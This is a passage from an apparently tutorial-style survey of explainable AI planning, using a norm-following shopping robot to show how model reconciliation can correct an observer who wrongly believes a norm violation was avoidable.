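# Explaining a robot's norm violation to someone who thinks it was avoidable

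## Why an observer may think a norm violation was avoidable

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A robot that plans its actions among people must also follow norms, such as a ban on stealing or a standing instruction from its owner. Sometimes every available plan breaks a norm, and the robot carries out the plan that breaks the least important one. An observer may understand the situation differently, and may well believe there was a plan that broke no norms. To that observer, the violation looks like carelessness or a defect. Explaining how the robot weighed its norms will not change this impression, because the disagreement is about which plans were available.

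### Planning models, norms and violation cost

A planning model describes a task in a form that a program can search. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard version, which has a finite set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the action is possible) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions that begins in the starting state, meets each action's preconditions and ends with the goal true. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and the planner searches for the lowest-cost plan.

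In a shop, "the robot is holding the watch" and "the robot has bought the watch" are facts, and buying the watch is an action. Its preconditions are that the robot has picked up the watch and can afford it. Its effects are that the robot has bought the watch and has less money. Changing one precondition or starting fact can add plans to the model or remove them.

Norms need a notation of their own, since they often concern a whole course of action and not just its end. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, work with an extension of linear temporal logic, which is ordinary logic plus operators for time: G for "always", F for "eventually", and two more for "next" and "until". They call their extension violation enumeration language. Their example robot has two norms:

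⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The upper formula forbids leaving the store with an object that the robot has not bought. The lower one requires the robot to leave with as many objects as possible. The ⟨o⟩ in front makes violations countable, so the penalty for breaking a norm is the number of objects for which the norm fails. Under a plain "for every object", one theft would break the ban as much as ten, so a robot that had already stolen something would have no reason to stop.

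Each norm also has a whole-number priority and a weight of zero or more. Let vᵢ(π) be the number of times plan π violates norm i, and let wᵢ be that norm's weight. The violation cost of π at priority p is the sum of wᵢ·vᵢ(π) over the norms with priority p. To compare two plans, the robot finds the highest priority at which their costs differ and takes the plan with the lower cost there. Weights therefore determine trade-offs only among norms of equal priority. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, use a party to illustrate the case where priorities differ: nobody would kill a guest to avoid having to remember the guest's name, however many names there were to forget.

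Arnold and colleagues add that these numbers matter only when the robot cannot satisfy all the norms together. When it can, it does so regardless of the ranking. A person who has watched the robot on ordinary days has therefore learned very little about how it ranks its norms, and may first see the ranking affect its behavior when something goes wrong.

### The shopping robot

The robot of Kasenberg and colleagues has gone shopping for a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford either but not both. It is also physically able to walk out with something it has not paid for. The ban on theft has priority 1 and the norm about bringing things home has priority 0. If each outcome is a pair (thefts, items missing), the possibilities rank as follows, best first:

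| What the robot does | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Buys one object and leaves the other | (0,1) |
| Leaves with nothing | (0,2) |
| Buys one object and takes the other unpaid | (1,0) |
| Takes one object unpaid and leaves the other | (1,1) |
| Takes both unpaid | (2,0) |

The outcome (0,0) is not in the table because nothing the robot can do in this shop leads to it. The robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves. Buying the watch would have been just as good, and when asked about the choice, the system answers that avoiding the glasses would not have broken more important rules.

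The norms' different priorities keep the robot from stealing. In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) give both norms a weight of 1 in the same shop. If the norms had also shared a priority, one theft and one missing item would have counted equally, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer the purchase to the theft.

Suppose an observer thinks the robot had enough money for both objects. The published example has no such observer. In a companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the user gives the robot enough money for only one item, so the observer could be that user, who handed over some cash without looking at the price tags. In the observer's model, the robot can pick up both objects, buy both and leave, with the outcome (0,0). That plan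 beats (0,1) under any ranking of the two norms that gives each of them some weight. The observer agrees with the robot about theft and about the errand, and reasons correctly from one false belief, that the robot could afford both objects, to the conclusion that it came home without the watch for no good reason.

### What "impossible" leaves out

The system Kasenberg and colleagues described in their 2020 paper takes "why" questions about any property of the robot's behavior that the system's logic can express. It first checks whether the property is true of what the robot did. If not, it corrects the question's false premise. For example, someone who asks why the robot bought nothing learns that it bought the glasses. If the property is true, the system sets all the norms aside and searches for any course of action that would make it false. If it finds none, it replies that the alternative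 was impossible. If it finds one, it plans again, treating the alternative as a norm that outranks all the others, and compares the new plan with the actual one.

The observer would naturally ask why the robot didn't buy everything. No sequence of actions would let the robot buy both objects, so the procedure ends at the search and the robot answers, "It was impossible for me to buy everything."

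This is true, but the system has no further explanation to give. The explanation it keeps in memory has four fields: a type, evidence about the actual behavior, an alternative course of action, and evidence about that alternative. For an impossibility, the last three are empty, so the system has no stored information for answering a follow-up question. Kasenberg and colleagues write in a footnote that the algorithm does not try to determine what about the environment rules the alternative out, and Arnold and colleagues report the same limitation a year later.

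The answer therefore neither states nor corrects the observer's false belief. It fits a shortage of money, but it fits equally well with a shop that sells one item per customer, a watch that another customer had reserved, a gripper that can carry only one thing, or a fault in the robot. An observer who feels sure there was enough money will probably consider the other explanations first, and may find the fault the most plausible. This observer needs to be told that the money did not cover both items.

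In the 2020 version of the shop, each object has a fact canAfford(x), and at the start the robot can afford the glasses and can also afford the watch. The observer correctly believes both facts. The observer's and robot's models differ on whether the robot has enough cash for both objects together, so a correction has to mention their combined price.

A differently worded question gets a longer answer that still doesn't address the observer's confusion. Suppose the observer asks why the robot did not leave the store while holding everything. The system replies that the robot could have done so but would have broken more important rules. Asked for details, it describes picking up both objects, buying the watch and leaving, then identifies the violation as leaving with the unpaid glasses, and ranks this as worse than leaving without the watch. This is a good explanation for someone who wonders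 how the robot ranks its norms, but our observer never had theft in mind. The system planned for "everything" in the robot's own model, where the only way to have no items missing is to steal at least one, whereas the observer meant (0,0), with no items missing and none stolen. A patient listener could infer the lack of money from the mention of theft, but the answer never states it.

This happens because the system has no representation of what the asker believes, as Arnold and colleagues state. They add that people "obtain precisely the information they ask for", but the observer does not know to ask about the money. The first of the two 2019 papers calls the approach an early step toward systems that can do model reconciliation with their users, and the 2020 paper also leaves model reconciliation to future work.

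### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti and colleagues argued in 2017 that most people judge a robot's plan by a model of their own, and that an explanation is needed when the plan that is best in the robot's model is not best in theirs. In earlier work, a planner justified its decisions in terms of its own model, which they called a "soliloquy" that may help an expert debug the planner. They proposed model reconciliation instead, in which the explanation tells people where their model is wrong and corrects no more than it has to. Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives or it may topple over. Tucking looks like wasted effort to a person who does not know this. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan the best one in their model too, even though that model still has other errors. *Explainable Planning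 for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still presents the need for explanation in nearly the same terms.

Chakraborti and colleagues mention a second way to deal with the mismatch: the robot can choose an explicable plan, one that already makes sense in the person's model. They warn that this may not always be feasible, and it is not feasible in the shop, because the plan the observer expects fails at the till. Leaving with both objects would superficially match the observer's expectation, but it would be theft. The remaining option is to correct the observer, at least when the observer is the one who is mistaken.

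### Three kinds of dispute

An observer may know the prices and the amount of cash but think a violation was avoidable because they have not done the arithmetic. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, treat this as a separate problem, in which the person has the right model but less computing power than the planner. Such a person needs help with the reasoning and has no false belief about the shop to correct. Observers who reason correctly may still think a violation was avoidable because of any of three different disagreements.

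**The observer is wrong about the world**, as in the example of the missing money. The observer might also be wrong about an action, for instance by assuming the shop lets customers pay the rest later. In both cases, the plan with outcome (0,0) exists only in the observer's model, and a true statement about the shop removes it from that model.

**The robot is wrong about the world.** It may have misread a price tag or missed a second banknote. If so, (0,0) was available, the observer is right, and the robot's confident claim that it was impossible is false. Kasenberg and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that their robot has perfect knowledge of how its environment works, which real robots do not have. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a wheelchair-mounted arm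 whose perception can fail. When the robot refuses to open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as already open, the user can object that it is closed, and the system can overwrite the entry.

These two disputes look the same to a bystander, since in both one party says there was enough money and the other says there wasn't. The only way to find out who is right is to check the cash against the price tags. A robot that assumes the observer is wrong in every such disagreement will sometimes talk a person out of a true belief.

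**The observer and the robot agree on the facts but rank the norms differently.** An observer may know that the money covered one item but think the errand mattered more than the ban on theft, and so prefer (1,0) to (0,1). Neither the observer's model nor the robot's contains a plan without violations. By "avoidable", the observer means that the robot could have avoided this violation by committing another. That is true, and correcting beliefs about money or prices would not change it. The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he concluded that an ethical dispute may remain unresolved even when people agree perfectly on the facts.

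The robot's ranking is itself a fact about the robot, so an observer can be wrong about it. An observer may wrongly think that the robot puts errands above the law, and the robot can correct that belief as it would any other. But correcting it does not show that the robot's ranking is the right one. Model reconciliation offers a remedy only for disputes in which one party is wrong about the shop, because only those disputes concern models of the world.

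The dialogue system in the companion paper by Kasenberg and colleagues lets a user change the robot's norms rather than the facts. A user can tell the robot to suppose that it did not have to leave with everything. The robot then reports that it would simply have left the store and broken no rules, even though the money and the prices are unchanged. The user can make the change permanent with a further command. The paper therefore describes agent and human as coming to understand each other's "models and values". It also raises the concern that a malicious user might delete a norm that ought to stay, a risk that does not arise in disputes about price tags.

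Giving a robot a new ranking may also be harder than it is in this shop, where priorities are explicit numbers. *RobotValues* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, as planners for household robots in situations where human values conflict. The models favored some values by default, and they struggled to follow explicit instructions to put a less favored value first.

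Actual complaints often mix these kinds of disagreement. According to the same summary of Stevenson, ethical arguments usually involve both belief and attitude, and attitudes determine which disputed beliefs are relevant. In the shop example, whether the money covered both items matters to the observer only because the observer minds theft. Someone who did not mind theft would expect the robot to come home with the watch either way. So it helps to ask a person who complains about the missing watch whether they would still complain if there had been money for only one item. If they say no, this suggests a disagreement about the facts, though the robot cannot tell from the answer which of them is wrong about the money.

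## Finding out what the observer expected and where the two models differ

An observer who complains about the missing watch expected a different plan, or kind of plan, which planning researchers call the foil. The robot has to learn what the foil is, check whether it would have worked, and work out which of the observer's beliefs made it look possible. If the robot guesses the wrong foil, it will correct something the observer never believed.

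### Getting the foil

A foil may be a complete plan, such as picking up both objects, buying the glasses, buying the watch and leaving. It may be partial, such as "buy the watch too", which leaves the other steps open. Or the observer may have no plan but feel sure that the robot could have managed without breaking a rule.

Most foils probably specify only part of a plan. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven forms that contrast the plan with something it might have contained. Each form is about whether the plan includes a particular action, when that action happens, or whether it comes before another. The most common form, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the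 plan at all. None of the seven mentions a rule, so the demand for "a plan that breaks no rule" needs separate treatment.

One question can also imply several foils. Krarup and colleagues retell a story in which the bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he chose banks over other targets, but not why he robbed anything. "Why didn't you bring the watch?" is ambiguous in the same way. The observer may have expected the robot to bring the watch instead of the glasses, to bring both and pay for both, or to bring the watch by any means. The robot should ask which the observer meant, because each foil needs a different answer.

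### Testing it in the robot's model

Once the robot has the foil, it can test it against its own facts, actions and norms. The test has four possible results.

| Result | Example in the shop | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The plan cannot be carried out | Buy the glasses, then the watch | Name the step that fails and the missing condition, then find out why the observer thought the condition held |
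| The plan works but breaks another norm | Buy the glasses and take the watch unpaid | Name the norm, compare violation costs and ask whether the observer ranks the norms the same way |
| The plan works and breaks no norm | None in the robot's model of this shop | Accept the complaint and look for the robot's error |
| No plan of that kind exists | Any plan that brings home both objects, paid for | Prove it, then find the belief that made such a plan seem possible |

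The robot can test a complete plan quickly by stepping through the actions, checking each one's preconditions and counting the norm violations. But a failed test rules out only that plan. If the robot explains that it can't buy the watch after buying the glasses, the observer may reply that it should have bought the watch first. That fails too, but the robot needs another test to show it. To rule out every plan of a kind, the robot has to search all of them.

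The foil may also be equally as good as the robot's plan, as with buying the watch instead of the glasses. The accurate answer is then that the robot could just as well have chosen the foil.

A planner that always minimizes violations would never miss a violation-free plan in its own model. But practical planners often stop at the first good plan they find, and a question can lead them to a better one. Krarup and colleagues generated questions at random for a set of benchmark problems and found many such cases among the harder ones. In a problem about moving and stacking crates, one question led to a plan about a third shorter than the original. An observer who suspects the robot overlooked something may therefore be right even when both models agree.

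### Adding the foil as a constraint

For a partial foil, the robot needs a planner to fill in the missing steps. Krarup and colleagues use a method they call model restriction, which turns the observer's question into a constraint φ that a plan either meets or fails. Combining φ with the robot's model Π gives a new model, Π × φ, and every plan for it is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. The system runs the original planner on Π × φ, checks the resulting plan against Π, and shows it beside the original plan.

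To force an action into the plan, the system adds a new fact, such as "has done this action", to the model. The fact starts out false, only the chosen action makes it true, and the goal requires it to be true. Any plan that reaches the goal must therefore include the action.

Their running example is a warehouse in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets in about 20 minutes. A user asks why Tom, which stops at the second pallet's shelf early on, does not load that pallet. In the new plan, Tom loads it and the job takes 23.5 minutes, so the user can see that the suggestion adds about three and a half minutes.

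The planner may satisfy the wording of a constraint without doing what the user meant. When the user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, the new plan sends Tom to shelf 4, has it set up the shelf for no purpose, and then continues as before. Krarup and colleagues offer a stricter translation that requires the action to contribute to a goal, and this produces a 29-minute plan that uses the shelf. The same problem arises in the shop example, where the robot can satisfy a demand to leave with everything by stealing. To test what the observer meant, the robot must also add its norms as constraints, which takes further translation when a norm covers a whole course of action.

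The extra planning is usually fast. Across 12 benchmark problems and 840 random questions, the median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every problem. But the planner found no plan for 86 of the questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one problem. Thirty of the 86 were requests for a plan without a certain action, the type of question that people in the question study used most. Krarup and colleagues could not determine whether the unsolved problems had no solution or only needed more time. A robot whose search fails this way would overstate its evidence if it told the observer that no such plan exists.

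A more basic limit of model restriction is that adding a constraint can only remove plans from the robot's model, and the plan of the observer in the shop was never in it. Restriction can show that the foil fails in the robot's model, but it cannot identify the belief that makes the foil work in the observer's model. Krarup and colleagues do not try to explain why a constrained problem has no solution, and their system is not given the user's model and does not learn it.

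### Ethical principles as constraints

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, apply the same method to moral rules. They give every action and every fact a utility, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad. They then define three principles and translate each into a change to the planning problem:

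- **Deontology** permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself. The system deletes the bad actions and plans with the rest.
- **Utilitarianism** permits a plan if no reachable final state has a higher total utility. The system lists the possible combinations of facts from best to worst and asks the planner to reach each in turn. It stops at the first one that the planner can reach. If that combination does not include the robot's original goal, no plan for the goal is permissible.
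- **Do-no-harm** permits a plan if it causes no bad fact that holds at the end. For each bad fact, the system adds a marker that records whether the robot's actions produced it. The new goal requires that each bad fact be either absent or not the robot's doing.

Their example is the trolley problem, in which a man can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. The utilities they assign to the final state total −4 if he does nothing and 4 if he pulls the lever, so utilitarianism permits only pulling it. Do-no-harm permits only doing nothing, and deontology permits both actions because neither is bad in itself.

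Suppose a user asks why the man should not pull the lever under do-no-harm. The system looks for a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies the principle. It finds none, so it drops the principle, plans again requiring only that the man pull the lever, and explains why the resulting plan is impermissible. A robot needs these two runs to distinguish the results in the table. If the planner finds a plan with the norms in force, the foil works and breaks no norms. If it finds one only after dropping them, the foil breaks a norm. If a complete search fails both times, the foil is impossible.

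The system also separates reasons that are enough to make a plan impermissible from reasons that an acceptable plan would have to remove. Under deontology, either of two bad actions is enough to make a plan impermissible, but an acceptable plan has to avoid both. If the robot named only one, the observer might propose an alternative that still breaks a norm.

Deontology and do-no-harm only classify a plan as permissible or impermissible. If a robot must break some norm, they would rule out every plan without ranking them. The robot would still need priorities and weights like those of the shopping robot to find the least bad plan.

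Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's principle. They recruited 300 people online and analyzed data from 245, after removing those who finished in under 3 minutes or took more than 30. Each participant read a robot's judgment of the trolley problem with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Half the versions were contrastive, meaning they also gave the robot's judgment of the alternative action. Participants then predicted how the robot would judge a new case, in which a man can stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge.

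The predictions depended strongly on the principle (F(6,944) = 33.45, p < 0.0001). Compared with the other groups, people who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing. This is good evidence that they had learned the principle, because the deontological and utilitarian robots had both approved of pulling the lever. Adding the alternative made no significant difference (the closest comparisons had p = 0.065 and p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that people may fill in the contrast themselves.

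The study had no group that saw a judgment without an explanation, and it used a single pair of dilemmas. It also concerned only the robot's values. Every participant read the same facts, so nobody had a false belief about which actions were possible. The result supports using such explanations when an observer is wrong about how the robot ranks its norms, but it doesn't show whether they would help an observer who is wrong about the money.

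### Estimating the observer's model

To correct that observer, the robot needs some idea of what they believe. The simplest approach, taken in the original work on model reconciliation, is to assume the robot already has a copy of the person's model, so it only has to compare the two models to find the differences. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, point out that this copy is an approximation, perhaps built from past interactions, and that it may be empty. They add that work of this kind also assumes that the robot's model is correct.

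**A set of possible models** lets the robot admit what it does not know. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, mark each uncertain part of the person's model with a probability. Suppose the shopping robot gives a probability of 0.7 that the observer thinks the cash covered both objects, and 0.2 that the observer thinks the shop lets customers pay later. If the two beliefs are independent, there are four possible models:

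| The observer believes | Probability |
|---|---|
| The cash was enough | 0.56 |
| The shop gives credit | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.24 |

Saying that the cash fell short is enough if the observer does not believe the shop gives credit. The probability of this is 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80, which Sreedharan and colleagues call the robustness of the explanation. If the robot adds that the shop gives no credit, robustness rises to 1, and the explanation works for every model in the set. They call such an explanation conformant.

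The number of models doubles with each uncertain belief. To avoid checking them all, Sreedharan and colleagues build two extreme models, one in which plans are as easy as possible to carry out and one in which they are as hard as possible. If the robot's plan can be carried out in the hardest model and is the best plan in the easiest model, it is the best plan in every model between them. This works because any better alternative in one of those models would also be available in the easiest model.

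Conformant explanations tell people things they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues warn may annoy them and reduce their trust. The robot can avoid this by asking first. In a search-and-rescue example, it asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. The commander says yes, which leaves only models in which the robot's route is the best one, so the robot has nothing more to explain. The approach depends on the list of uncertain beliefs. If the robot never considered that the observer might believe in credit, it can't discover that belief by assigning probabilities to the ones on its list.

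A robot with no such list can learn from other people's reactions. Sreedharan and colleagues describe training a model on users' reactions to predict which steps of a plan a person will find reasonable after hearing certain facts. This approach assumes that the new observer resembles the earlier ones. Alternatively, the robot can assume that the observer knows a simplified version of its own model and add facts until the foil fails.

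**A dialogue** needs no prior estimate. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) describes a method in which the robot proposes its plan together with a correction, which is empty at first. The person can accept, say that part of the correction does not apply to their model, say which step of the robot's plan looks impossible, or offer a lower-cost plan. If they offer one, the robot tests it in its own model and uses the point where it fails to choose the next correction.

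There can be several reasons why an observer did not expect a failure. In the shop, the robot cannot buy the watch after buying the glasses. The observer may not know that a purchase requires enough money, or may not realize that paying for the glasses leaves too little for the watch. The method puts the possible corrections in a queue, tries smaller ones first, and discards those that the observer says do not apply.

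Ho and Tran tested this on 12 problems from three standard planning domains, making the person's model wrong in six different ways. The dialogues took at most seven rounds and produced the same answers as systems that had the person's model in advance. One run lasted 4,124 seconds, all but 4 of them spent on planning. The "person" was a second program that always answered truthfully, interpreted every message correctly and found the best plan in its own model, whereas real observers may not reliably do any of these things.

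**A weighted set of beliefs** also shows how firmly the observer holds each one. Vasileiou and colleagues represent the observer's model as logical statements φᵢ with weights wᵢ. The probability of a state of the world ω is proportional to exp(Σ wᵢ), summed over the statements true in ω. States that contradict firmly held beliefs are therefore unlikely, though not impossible.

One of Vasileiou and colleagues' abstract examples can be applied to the shop case. The observer believes that they handed over a large banknote and that a large banknote means the money was not short, and each belief has a weight of 2. The robot wants to convey that no violation-free plan existed, which has a probability of 0.5 in the observer's model. It could say that the money was short and that this ruled out such a plan. If the observer accepted both statements, the probability would rise to 1. But the two statements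 have a joint probability of just under 0.1 in the observer's model, so the observer will probably not accept them. If the robot first denies that a large banknote was enough, their joint probability rises to 0.5. So an explanation that would settle the matter if believed may fail because it leaves a conflicting belief in place. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the robot already has the weights, and they leave how to obtain them to future work.

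### Predicting the difference from a question

The wheelchair-mounted robot of Besch and colleagues infers the difference from the question itself, without storing a model of the user. It expects questions of the form "Why can't you do this with that object?" A language model extracts the action and the object, then compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order:

1. Is the object in the robot's database at all?
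2. Can the robot already perform the action, so that there is no real disagreement?
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene?
4. Is an unmet precondition blocking the action? If not, the system concludes that nobody has trained the robot to do it.

The first mismatch becomes the explanation. If a user asks why the robot cannot pour from a thermos, the answer may be that the robot believes it isn't holding a thermos. This would help in the shop only if the observer asked about a single blocked action. Asking "Why can't you buy the watch?" after the robot had paid for the glasses would lead to the explanation that it lacked the money. "Why didn't you buy everything?" isn't about a single action, and Besch and colleagues leave explanations of longer plans to future work.

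They evaluated the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It explained missing objects correctly in 100% of runs and unmet preconditions in 78.8%. Its suggestions for recovering from a failure to locate an object were correct in 78.1%. Many of the errors came from unhelpful names in the robot's records. For example, the robot listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. A dictionary of such terms raised the score for preconditions to 92.4%. The same language model did considerably worse on every test when it had only the camera image and a general description of the task, without the robot's records.

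One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers by comparing them with explanations the researchers had written in advance, and the two graders agreed closely. The scores therefore show that the system can find the relevant entry in the robot's records. The user study that Besch and colleagues propose would need to test whether that entry matches what a real user wrongly believed.

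Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, also use a language model, but they assume that neither party starts with a complete model. According to the version in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), the robot can also start reconciliation without being asked a question, when the person's behavior departs from what it expected. That work concentrates on cases where both models are correct but incomplete, so combining them gives the truth. The shop case is harder because the observer's belief about the money contradicts the robot's, so a combined model can't keep both.

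### Signs that the estimate is wrong

If the observer replies "I knew that", the robot was wrong about what they didn't know. If they accept that the cash fell short but repeat the foil and still expect both objects, the robot has probably missed a second belief, perhaps about credit, that also makes the foil work. If they offer a new foil, it shows which plans they still think possible.

Agreement is weaker evidence about the person's model. In one of Ho and Tran's examples, a person and a robot plan how to rearrange two stacked blocks. After two corrections they agree on a plan, although the person is still wrong about when the robot can lift one block off another. The error makes no difference to that task and shows up only in another one, with three blocks. Krarup and colleagues (2021) note that when a user stops asking questions, their system cannot determine whether the user has accepted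 the plan or given up. A robot that treats silence as agreement may still have the same wrong estimate of the person's model in the next dispute.

### False beliefs and unfinished reasoning

All these methods look for a false or missing belief, but some observers have the facts right and just have not worked out what follows from them. Krarup and colleagues describe each party by a model Π and a planning capability C, which either turns the model into a plan or fails to. The person and the planner disagree when C^H(Π^H) ≠ C^P(Π^P), where H stands for the human and P for the planner. They can disagree even if their models are identical, and the planner may be the one that has not reasoned far enough.

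The robot can tell the two cases apart by testing the foil again in its estimate of the observer's model. If the foil works there, the complaint comes from a false belief, and correcting it should help. If the foil fails there too, the observer already has the facts that rule it out but has not put them together, so repeating those facts will probably not help. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem, breaking it into smaller parts, or showing the person a specific example plan to compare with the robot's.

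This second test is only as reliable as the estimate, and Sreedharan and colleagues say the field is still far from modeling people's reasoning abilities accurately. In the shop, the robot can simply ask the observer how much money there was and what each object cost, then check whether all three numbers are right.

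## Computing the smallest correction to the observer's model

An observer who is wrong about the money may also be wrong about other things, many of them unrelated to the complaint. Once the robot has estimated the observer's model, it must choose which errors to correct. Correcting all of them always works but may take a long time. If the robot corrects too few, another plan will still look better to the observer than the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues turned this choice into a search problem with an exact test for success.

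### Corrections as edits to a set

They write each model M as a set of short statements, Γ(M). There are six kinds of statement:

- fact f is true at the start
- the goal requires f
- action a has f as a precondition
- action a makes f true
- action a makes f false
- action a has cost c

The differences between the robot's model M^R and the observer's model M^H are the statements that appear in only one of them. An edit adds or removes a single statement.

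Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, give a compact definition of the edits a robot may make. A correction E consists of statements to add, ε⁺, and statements to remove, ε⁻, where

ε⁺ ⊆ Γ(M^R) \ Γ(M^H)

ε⁻ ⊆ Γ(M^H) \ Γ(M^R)

The robot may add only statements that are in its own model and missing from the observer's, and it may remove only statements that are in the observer's model and missing from its own. The corrected model, M^H + E, has the set (Γ(M^H) \ ε⁻) ∪ ε⁺, where ε⁻ contains the removed statements, ε⁺ contains the added ones, and the backslash means "without". Every edit therefore moves the observer's model toward the robot's. For example, the robot can't claim that the till was broken just because this would end the argument. A correction may still be false, since the robot's own model may be wrong.

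Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there. Let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. If π is the robot's plan, a correction is complete when

C(π, M^H + E) = C*(M^H + E)

In the corrected model, no plan is better than the robot's, though others may be equally good. The model reconciliation problem is to find such a correction, given the robot's model, the observer's model, and a plan that is optimal in the robot's model. A solution always exists, because correcting every difference turns the observer's model into the robot's.

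The condition covers every alternative, including those the observer never mentioned. Even if the observer's complaint is that the robot's plan could not have worked, showing that it could is not enough, because another error in the observer's model may still make some alternative look better.

The condition also assumes that the observer can find the best plan in their own model. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) suggest relaxing the condition by accepting a correction that brings the robot's plan within some margin of the best plan. Besch and colleagues object to the focus on optimality itself. Their robot explains mismatches whether or not they affect which plan is best.

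### Four explanations for the Fetch robot

The Fetch robot, which must tuck its arm before driving, shows how much the choice of corrections can matter. Its task is to carry a block from one place to another. It picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. The observer expects the same plan without the tuck, and their model lacks three statements that the robot's contains:

- **Arm:** driving requires a tucked arm.
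- **Torso:** driving requires a lowered torso.
- **Link:** tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Both models also contain a separate crouching action, which lowers the torso and leaves the arm alone.

Chakraborti and colleagues compare several kinds of explanation, four of which matter here. A plan patch explanation lists every difference that concerns an action in the robot's plan. A model patch explanation lists every difference. For the Fetch, both contain all three statements, because each statement is about tucking or driving.

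A minimally complete explanation is the smallest complete correction. Here it is Arm alone, which rules out the plan without the tuck.

This explanation can stop working if the observer later learns something else that is true, and they may then understand the plan less well than before. Suppose they learn Torso. They still think tucking affects only the arm, so they now expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, and the robot's plan looks as if it should fail.

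A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest complete correction that stays complete whatever further true corrections the observer receives. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of two corrections, Torso and Link. After hearing these, the observer sees tucking and crouching as equally good ways to prepare for driving, so the robot's plan ties for best. Learning Arm later only rules out crouching as an alternative.

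The minimally complete explanation consists of one statement, Arm, which is not in the published monotonic pair. A robot that gives the shorter explanation first and later decides to make it monotonic may therefore have started with a statement that the published pair does not use. In this example, the robot can add Link, because a check of all eight combinations of the three statements shows that Arm and Link also form a monotonic pair.

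### From action cost to violation cost

Unlike the Fetch's observer, who objects to a wasted step, the observer in the shop objects to a broken norm, so action cost is the wrong measure for that complaint. Sreedharan and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that another measure of preference, such as the similarity between plans, could replace action cost without changing the search, because the search uses the measure only to evaluate each candidate model and to decide when to stop. The norm-based version below is an extension for the shopping example. It does not come from their papers or from those of Kasenberg and colleagues, and it is untested.

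Let V(π, M) be the violation cost of plan π in model M, with one total for each priority, highest first. A plan that cannot be carried out ranks below every plan that can. Let V*(M) be the best violation cost that any plan achieves in M. The completeness condition becomes

V(π, M^H + E) = V*(M^H + E)

In the shop, each outcome is a pair (thefts, items missing), and only (0,0) is better than the robot's (0,1). A correction is therefore complete when the robot's plan still works in the corrected model and no plan in that model avoids every violation.

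Wasted effort no longer counts under this condition. If the robot circled the shop three times before buying the glasses, the outcome would still be (0,1), and the robot would have nothing to explain. The robot could also handle complaints about effort by using action cost to break ties between plans with equal violation costs.

The condition also requires the observer's model to contain norms. In the example below, both models contain the same norms with the same ranking, so the robot and the observer differ only about the shop. If the observer were mistaken about the robot's ranking, the robot could add statements such as "the ban on theft has priority 1" to the sets and correct them in the same way as action costs.

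### Four differences in the shop

Suppose that each object costs one coin and the robot has one coin. The robot has no bank card, and the observer does not think it has one. The two models differ on four points:

- **D1:** The observer believes the robot has a second coin, which it does not.
- **D2:** The observer does not know that the shop has a cash machine.
- **D3:** The observer does not know that withdrawing money requires a card.
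- **D4:** The observer does not know that the shop has freshly painted walls.

The observer expects the robot to buy both objects with two coins. The table shows the best plan in the observer's model after various corrections.

| Corrected | Best plan in the observer's model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buy both with the two coins | (0,0) |
| D2, D3 and D4 | Buy both with the two coins | (0,0) |
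| D1 | Buy one object | (0,1) |
| D1 and D2 | Buy one, withdraw a coin, buy the other | (0,0) |
| D1 and D3 | Buy one object | (0,1) |
| D1, D2 and D3 | Buy one object | (0,1) |

The minimally complete explanation is D1, that there was only one coin. No other single correction works, because each would leave the second coin in the observer's model. After hearing D1, the observer accepts that the watch had to stay behind.

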